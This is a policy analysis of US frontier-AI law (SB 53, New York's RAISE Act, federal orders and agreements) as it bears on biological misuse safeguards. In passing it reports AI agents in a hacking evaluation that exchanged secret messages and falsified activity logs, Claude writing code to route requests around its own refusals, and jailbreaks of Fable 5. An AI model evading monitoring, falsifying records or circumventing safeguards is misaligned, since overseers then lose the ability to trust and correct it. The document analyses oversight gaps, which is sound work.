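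### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. Those closest to biological access controls are:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards that follow from the company's assessments
- the review of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use
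- the use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased weights

The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them and does not specify a pathogen, a benchmark or an acceptable failure rate for a filter.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a biological filter on every model past the novice threshold, then switches the filter off on one model to save computing power. Before 2026 it would have risked only embarrassment. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty because the company failed to comply with its own framework, without having to prove that anyone was harmed or that the filter was necessary.

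A second company that promised only to consider "appropriate safeguards" could probably omit the same filter without breaking the law, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The European code limits this problem by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations and appropriate safeguards whatever a company's framework contains. California has no such requirement, so a company that faithfully follows a weak biological plan complies with SB 53. The company probably could not leave biology out of its framework, because the statute defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which include biological weapons.

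SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework. The company must review it every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a biological threshold without anyone's approval and explain the change up to a month later. This is a realistic concern. A Future of Life Institute assessment, cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

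The first public accusation under the law concerned cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the framework called for protections against deception and sabotage in any model with high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk. OpenAI disputed the allegation. The group needed no special access to make its case, because it could compare the framework with what OpenAI had published about the model. An outsider could check a promise about biological filters in the same way, if the promise was specific enough.

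### What developers must disclose

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer can publish this information in a system card or model card instead of a separate report.

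The leading developers already publish such cards, so the main change is the deadline. Google's weeks-long delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the model was above the computing threshold. California's law also gives the public more information than the European code, which requires published summaries only in some cases. But California's officials receive much less than the European AI Office, which gets full test results and sample answers that they do not.

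A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redaction is clearly appropriate in biology, but under the law no official routinely receives the unredacted version and can judge whether the company removed too much.

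The ban on materially false or misleading statements partly makes up for this. A developer that told the public its biological filters were reliable, while its own tests showed that they often failed, would risk a penalty. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that overestimated its filters because it tested them badly might avoid a penalty.

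A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. This could matter for biology because the helpful-only versions that developers keep for testing give the most dangerous help. The summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't specify how thorough the assessments must be.

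### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- access to, alteration of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
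- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce that behaviour

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require someone to have suffered harm, and the fourth concerns a deceptive model. Developers would not have to report a person who deceives them to get biological help, or the theft of a model able to guide a weapons project until someone was hurt. The European code, by contrast, requires them to report such a theft within five days.

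SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The law would therefore not clearly require a developer to call the police if it learned that a user had obtained workable help with a pathogen and was about to release it. Any responsible company would call anyway.

Employees may be a better source of early warning. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection can therefore cover an employee who reports an inadequate biological filter, even if the company has fully followed its framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors each quarter.

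The weakness of California's whistleblower protections is their narrow coverage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that reduced the group protected. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biologist who tests models for weapons uplift should qualify, but an engineer on another team who notices that someone has disabled a filter might not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the whole scheme, though it is accurate for employees outside the safety teams who see a danger that breaks no law.

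### Who checks, and the penalty

Covered employees can sue a developer that breaks the whistleblower rules, but only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not specify how to count violations, for example whether a company that skips a promised biological test on three models has committed one or three. For a large developer, $1 million is negligible, and it is far less than the EU's turnover-based fines, so any deterrent would have to come from bad publicity and the lawsuit itself.

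No official routinely inspects a developer's biological controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement of SB 53 will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits and a means of shutting a model down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to Mission Local. An auditor could have checked whether a company's biological filter was running even if the state had no reason to suspect a problem.

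Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment while experts still disagree about what dangerous behaviour is and how to measure it. This is a good argument against writing a particular biological test into law, since a test can soon become too easy. It is a weaker argument against audits, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without deciding which tests are best.

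### New York's June 2025 bill

The original RAISE bill would have gone further than California's law by limiting what a developer could release. A New York State Senate press release listed bioweapons among the bill's targets. It cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that passed in June, required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from releasing a model if doing so would still create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes that included a biological weapon that the model had materially enabled. The model's help did not have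 to be at an expert's level.

The release ban applies to *unreasonable* risk, so it is closer to negligence than to strict liability, meaning responsibility without fault. A court would ask what a sensible developer would have done. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) nevertheless discusses the ban under the heading of strict liability. The bill's rule on attackers also resembles negligence. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the harm would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attack was a reasonably foreseeable result, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented it. A case about a biological weapon would probably have depended on whether the developer should have had a better filter.

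A court could thus have found a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company had followed its own plan. SB 53 does not allow this. But the bill did not define "unreasonable," so a developer might have learned where the limit was only after losing a case. It would probably have looked to its competitors' practices, and the leading companies' voluntary controls could gradually have become a minimum standard for the rest.

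The June bill also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, and to show the attorney general the safety plan on request, redacted only where federal law required it. The attorney general could have sought a court order as well as a penalty, and such an order might have stopped a release or restored a missing safeguard.

### What the amendment changed

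Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes that lawmakers still had to pass separately. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California Governor Gavin Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York copied most of it. The table compares the three texts.

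| | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Model above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or a cheaper model distilled from one; more than $100 million spent in total | Same as SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
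| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised use of a model reportable | No | Yes, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | No |
| Exclusion for public information | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk, so in that one respect it is broader than the bill it replaced. But it removed nearly every provision that could have tested a biological safeguard against a standard other than the company's own.

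New York kept or added some requirements that California lacks. The text of its amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each one. A vague paragraph about biological filters would be harder to defend under the New York wording. The 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which stops a company from delaying its report until an internal investigation ends.

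The larger addition is a developer-funded office within the state's Department of Financial Services. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The statement must list the company's owners, addresses and contacts. This resembles registration more than licensing, since the office cannot reject a statement for weak biological safeguards. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

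The office can also write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could probably require developers to report serious failures of their biological filters, even though the statute's definition of an incident excludes them. It would have weaker authority to dictate how well a filter must work, because its rulemaking power is tied to carrying out an act about disclosure. New York's future requirements for biology depend heavily on these rules, which the office has not yet written. The amended act has no whistleblower provisions.

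Some commentary still describes the older text. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, for example, says that developers may not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed a bill containing that ban, but the version that takes effect in January 2027 does not include it.

### Public facts that a model assembles

Both laws exclude from their definitions of catastrophic risk any biological risk that comes from information the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. These risks may be hard to separate from the rest. The purpose of the exclusion is reasonable, since a developer should not be held responsible for information that anyone can read in a textbook. Anthropic's uplift scale uses a similar baseline.

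But a model can help a novice a great deal without revealing anything secret. If fifty papers each contain one useful step or warning, a model could find those papers, put the steps in order, resolve contradictions and explain the result to someone who could not have understood the papers. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers this answer because every fact in it is public.

The statutory wording supports the opposite view. The information must be public in a substantially similar *form*, and fifty scattered papers are not similar in form to one ordered plan. If only the individual facts mattered, the phrase about form would be redundant. The exclusion also removes only the risk from information, while the definition of catastrophic risk concerns assistance. An expert assistant selects, adapts and corrects information, and when a model works out why a particular experiment failed,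 no publication contains its answer. Under SB 53, courts should also interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which include alerting the public to serious risks from frontier models.

The exclusion is better read as protecting a model that repeats a published protocol but not one that builds a protocol from fragments, though a court might not agree. "Substantially similar" is a matter of degree, and a developer would have a stronger case if a review article had already gathered most of the steps. The doubt also helps developers before any case reaches court, because they could design their biological tests on the assumption that the exclusion covers assembled public facts.

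Under the exclusion, the public source cannot be another foundation model, so a developer cannot treat dangerous information as public just because a rival's model provides it. SB 53 does not forbid a company from weighing rival models in a release decision, which Google DeepMind's framework allows, but the risk remains within the legal definition, and the company must still assess it and summarise the result.

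### Anthropic's five cases of biological misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides a realistic test of the incident rules. It describes five cases in which scientists used the company's models for work that could support biological weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private firm had published such evidence before.

The most elaborate case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, which a military research institute was to carry out, would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform disguised the scientists' location and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.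 Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later wrote much of the code for routing questions around its own refusals, which the operator presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also gave editorial help with the chikungunya research.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting highly pathogenic bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company judged that these two models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

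The filters blocked less in the remaining cases. In about an hour, a customer of a covert reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons, and one told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filters largely allowed this work because Anthropic designed them to keep known mass-casualty weapons away from novices.

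Combs (2026) reported the disclosure under a headline, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, that is stronger than the evidence. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm, but it treats the cases as a warning. A 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse.

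On the facts Anthropic disclosed, none of the five cases was a critical safety incident under SB 53. The users reached the models through ordinary accounts and resellers rather than by stealing model weights. Anthropic described no death, injury or other harm. It did not lose control of the models, and the deception came from the users rather than the models. The amended New York act uses the same definition, so its 72-hour reporting deadline would not have applied either. The result would be the same even if a user had been a terrorist with a workable plan, as long as Anthropic had banned the account before anyone was hurt.

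New York's June 2025 bill might have required Anthropic to report some of these cases. It covered unauthorised use of a frontier model and critical failures of technical controls, if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". People who disguise their location to get around a regional ban are using a model without authorisation. The chikungunya and orthopoxvirus cases would have been the strongest candidates, if the models involved were large enough to qualify. The subject of the bird flu work was at least as worrying, but Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 may not have met the bill's size and cost thresholds, and they gave little uplift. Anthropic could have argued that therapeutic research on toxins showed no increased risk of mass casualties.

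Under that bill, Anthropic would have had to make these judgements within 72 hours and defend them to the state. In fact, it gave government authorities its findings on the chikungunya platform and told the public roughly four months after the first blocked request. This was more than either law would have required, and another developer could lawfully have told neither the government nor the public.

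A duty to report every suspicious biology question would give officials too many false alarms, so the law has to specify what triggers a report. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, proposes agreeing on specific warning signs in advance and pairing each with an action. One sign is evidence that a person without advanced training has used AI to overcome experimental problems that previously needed expert judgement. A law could require a report at that point, well before anyone is hurt. In the California and New York laws, the biological trigger is instead the harm that the controls are supposed to prevent.

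### Enforcement to date

California's officials have so far concentrated on hacking. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that the incident did not qualify because a reportable incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

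The second reason is debatable. The law excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. Outside investigators reported later in August that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The same question could arise in biology if a model hid dangerous abilities during a test designed to measure something else.

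At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders have little way to learn how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027. If companies report only what the law requires, those summaries will probably contain almost nothing about biological misuse.

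Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta had meanwhile opened a formal investigation, and he served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The subpoena partly addresses the complaint that California must rely on tips, since the state can demand documents once it has a reason to investigate. A public hack provides such a reason, but a biological filter that fails without visible consequences probably would not.

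Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that he accused the company of making AI agents without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect users. SB 53 penalises missing documents and reports, misleading statements and departures from a company's own framework, but not inadequate safeguards in themselves. The suit could still matter for biology, because if a court holds OpenAI liable for weak safeguards under other California law, developers would face a standard that SB 53 does not contain.

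In September, Newsom also ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations and signed a separate bill, SB 813, that sets up a framework for independent safety assessments, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, although federal efforts to override state laws could undo the laws in all three states.

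*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own safeguards while government gathers evidence and checks their claims. It also calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The present law falls short on incident information most clearly in biology, because SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report any of its five cases, which are the kind of evidence the approach needs.

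## United States executive orders and agreements with developers

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to test its models for biological danger or to limit who can get biological help from them. Presidents have instead used executive orders, memoranda and agreements, which vary widely in legal force. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it can bind a company only through a power that Congress has already granted, such as export controls. Without such a power, the government can only request a company's voluntary cooperation.

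The table runs from the most binding instrument to the least.

| Instrument | What it asks, and of whom | Does it cover biology? | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 (lifted after 18 days) | Anthropic: obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to two models | No, the concern was hacking | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 (rescinded January 2025) | Developers of the largest models: report on training, security and test results | Yes | A fine or prison |
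| Procurement conditions | Companies that sell models to agencies: whatever the contract requires | They could | Loss of the contract |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers of models with advanced hacking ability: up to 30 days of early government access | No | No stated penalty |
| Federal testing agreements, since 2024 | Companies that sign: access to major new models | Yes, in practice | No penalty |
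| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies: four layers of controls and audits | Yes | No penalty |
| National Security Memorandum 25 (2024) and AI Action Plan (2025) | Federal agencies: test models with willing developers | Yes | Nothing, since they place no duty on companies |

### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), the only federal instrument so far to require developers in general to disclose biological test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from companies about industries important to national defence. The order required the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports from any company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological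 sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. The order therefore covered specialised biological models that the California and New York laws omit.

Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and how the model had performed when testers attacked it. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop or use biological weapons. But companies did not have to run these tests.

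A company that wilfully refused to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. The stronger deterrent was that its executives risked up to a year in prison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The department had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

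The reporting duty would have given federal officials something like the Model Report that the European AI Office now receives, though with less detail. A later president could revive the duty without a new law as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act's information powers in force. The idea still receives some attention. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), includes an appendix on the act.

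### Testing by agreement

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, dealt with biology more directly but gave orders only to agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute, an office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's main contact for developers. The institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, including tests of whether the models could speed up work on biological or chemical weapons. The memorandum also told agencies to plan classified evaluations of those threats. Classification matters in biology because a realistic test may need details that nobody should publish.

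The institute had already signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That November, it and its British counterpart published a test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered biological abilities. The agreements therefore led to biological testing, which the reporting duty is not known to have done. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. The institute also had no power to delay a release because of its findings.

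Trump's administration kept the office and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for CAISI to lead government evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, including CBRN weapons, in partnership with their developers. The two administrations held opposite views on AI regulation, but both wanted the government to test models for biological danger, and both let developers decline.

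The office now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with a September 2026 order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Its first benchmark built with an outside partner appeared on 28 October. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI developed the test, called DualChem, under an agreement announced in February 2025. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models answered most questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit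 low.

The government chose chemistry as the partnership's first subject and has not announced a biological counterpart. DualChem still shows what CAISSI can add without the power to compel developers. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, which makes a good score more credible than one on a widely circulated test. But the benchmark took 20 months to arrive, and developers released several generations of models in that time. No company has to reach a particular score.

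### Executive Order 14409 and its hacking threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in May he abandoned a draft that would have asked for 90 days of access. The final version works in stages, according to the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

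A group of agencies that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development will qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for a period of up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". This period can end well before the public gets the model. The developer and the government choose the partners together, with the aim of letting organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable tool.

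Every step depends on the developer's consent, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

The agencies wrote the detailed framework over the summer, and officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 4 August. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to it. The White House declined to publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so officials chose to keep the framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models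 remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

Outsiders know about the review only through people who attended the briefings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but the last two terms are not clearly defined. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This is sensible for testing safeguards, since an early version may lack the filters used in the public release, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch.

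The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. These changes would make the process more reliable, but it would still measure only models' hacking ability.

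### What the omission of biology means

The order does not mention biology. This may have little effect on which of the largest general-purpose models the government sees, because a model at the frontier in computer security is usually near the frontier in science too. But a model could be excellent at virology and ordinary at hacking, and the order gives no reason to designate it. A specialised biological model would almost certainly not be designated.

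The order doesn't tell officials who have a model for 30 days to test its biological capabilities, but they could, and the reported phrase "national security risk" is broad enough to include weapons. The NSA's expertise is in codes and networks, so a serious biological review would have to come from CAISSI and the laboratories it works with. Neither CAISSI nor the laboratories have an equivalent of the covered-model designation, so the government has no formal threshold for dangerous biological ability as it does for hacking.

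Adding biology to the list would not be enough, because the order's method of defence works poorly against disease. Early access protects a bank because its engineers can fix a software flaw within days, but nobody can develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine in a month. In biology, the government would get more from early access by trying to bypass the developer's filters, checking how the developer vets researchers, and confirming that the weights are secure. The trusted partners would also need to change, because the order selects them to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and a vaccine laboratory would not obviously qualify.

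### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, mentions biology. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign it. The text is very short. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control.

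The first layer is the controls, which monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including risks in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, during training and use. The second is a separate internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and whether someone fixes the problems it finds. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is a committee of independent board members, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

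The arrangement would catch several ordinary failures in a biological filter. If an update disabled the filter for some customers and the engineers who run it did not notice, the internal team should. If that team came under pressure to stay quiet before a launch, the auditor could report the fault to directors who do not manage the product. Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, also because people are poor judges of work that their bonuses depend on.

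The Accord's main addition to earlier promises is an outside audit of developers' controls. In 2023, companies agreed to let outsiders test their models before release, which shows what a model can do. Auditors of the controls would check whether the safeguards work, including after release. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires such an audit. The Accord as reported sets no standard for the audit, so an auditor could confirm that a filter works as designed even if the design lets through half of all dangerous requests.

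Nobody enforces the Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the Accord, told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

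California's SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, so a signatory that added the outside audit to its framework would make that promise enforceable in the state. This could give the promise more force than its federal sponsor did. Whether the six signatories make this change will be a useful early sign of how seriously they take the Accord.

### The order that took Fable offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department forced the world's most capable public model off the market, although federal policy had appeared entirely voluntary ten days earlier.

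On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, a less restricted version, for defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. Wilful breaches of export law can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

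The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 arose from concerns about hacking rather than biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers bypassed some of the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the same things. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, warned that applying such a standard to all developers would essentially stop all frontier releases, since no developer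 can prevent every jailbreak.

That is an interested party's account, but the technical comparison is specific enough for others to check. CAISI later tested the safeguards and agreed, in Anthropic's words, that they were "extraordinarily strong". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he identified CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. The government has not published the assessment behind the letter.

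On 26 June Lutnick eased the restriction by allowing certain organisations to use Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited "significant progress" in the talks. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

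Anthropic also agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke these commitments. Anthropic publicly promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, as well as quick notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse. Because biological weapons are relevant to national security, a pressure campaign about hacking may have given the government more access to biological controls than any instrument written for that purpose.

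### Whether Commerce had the power

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. No earlier letter had applied to every foreigner in the world, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this one the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

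According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal authorities: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for turning a rule about listed countries into a worldwide licence requirement.

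A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user in Canada who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but not the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. A bill to extend the department's powers to remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it did not already have those powers.

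Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to enough questions. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from the program a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive, although a court might be reluctant to second-guess a national security judgement. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the restriction a week later, which made a ruling much less urgent.

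Members of Congress also complained about the process. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent by House members on 18 June, described the action as a significant new use of export powers. Kessler confirmed at the July hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the action, and said the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Skipping that review would be a more serious defect in a biological case, because much of the government's knowledge of weapons and pathogens is outside Commerce.

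### Could the same power protect biological controls?

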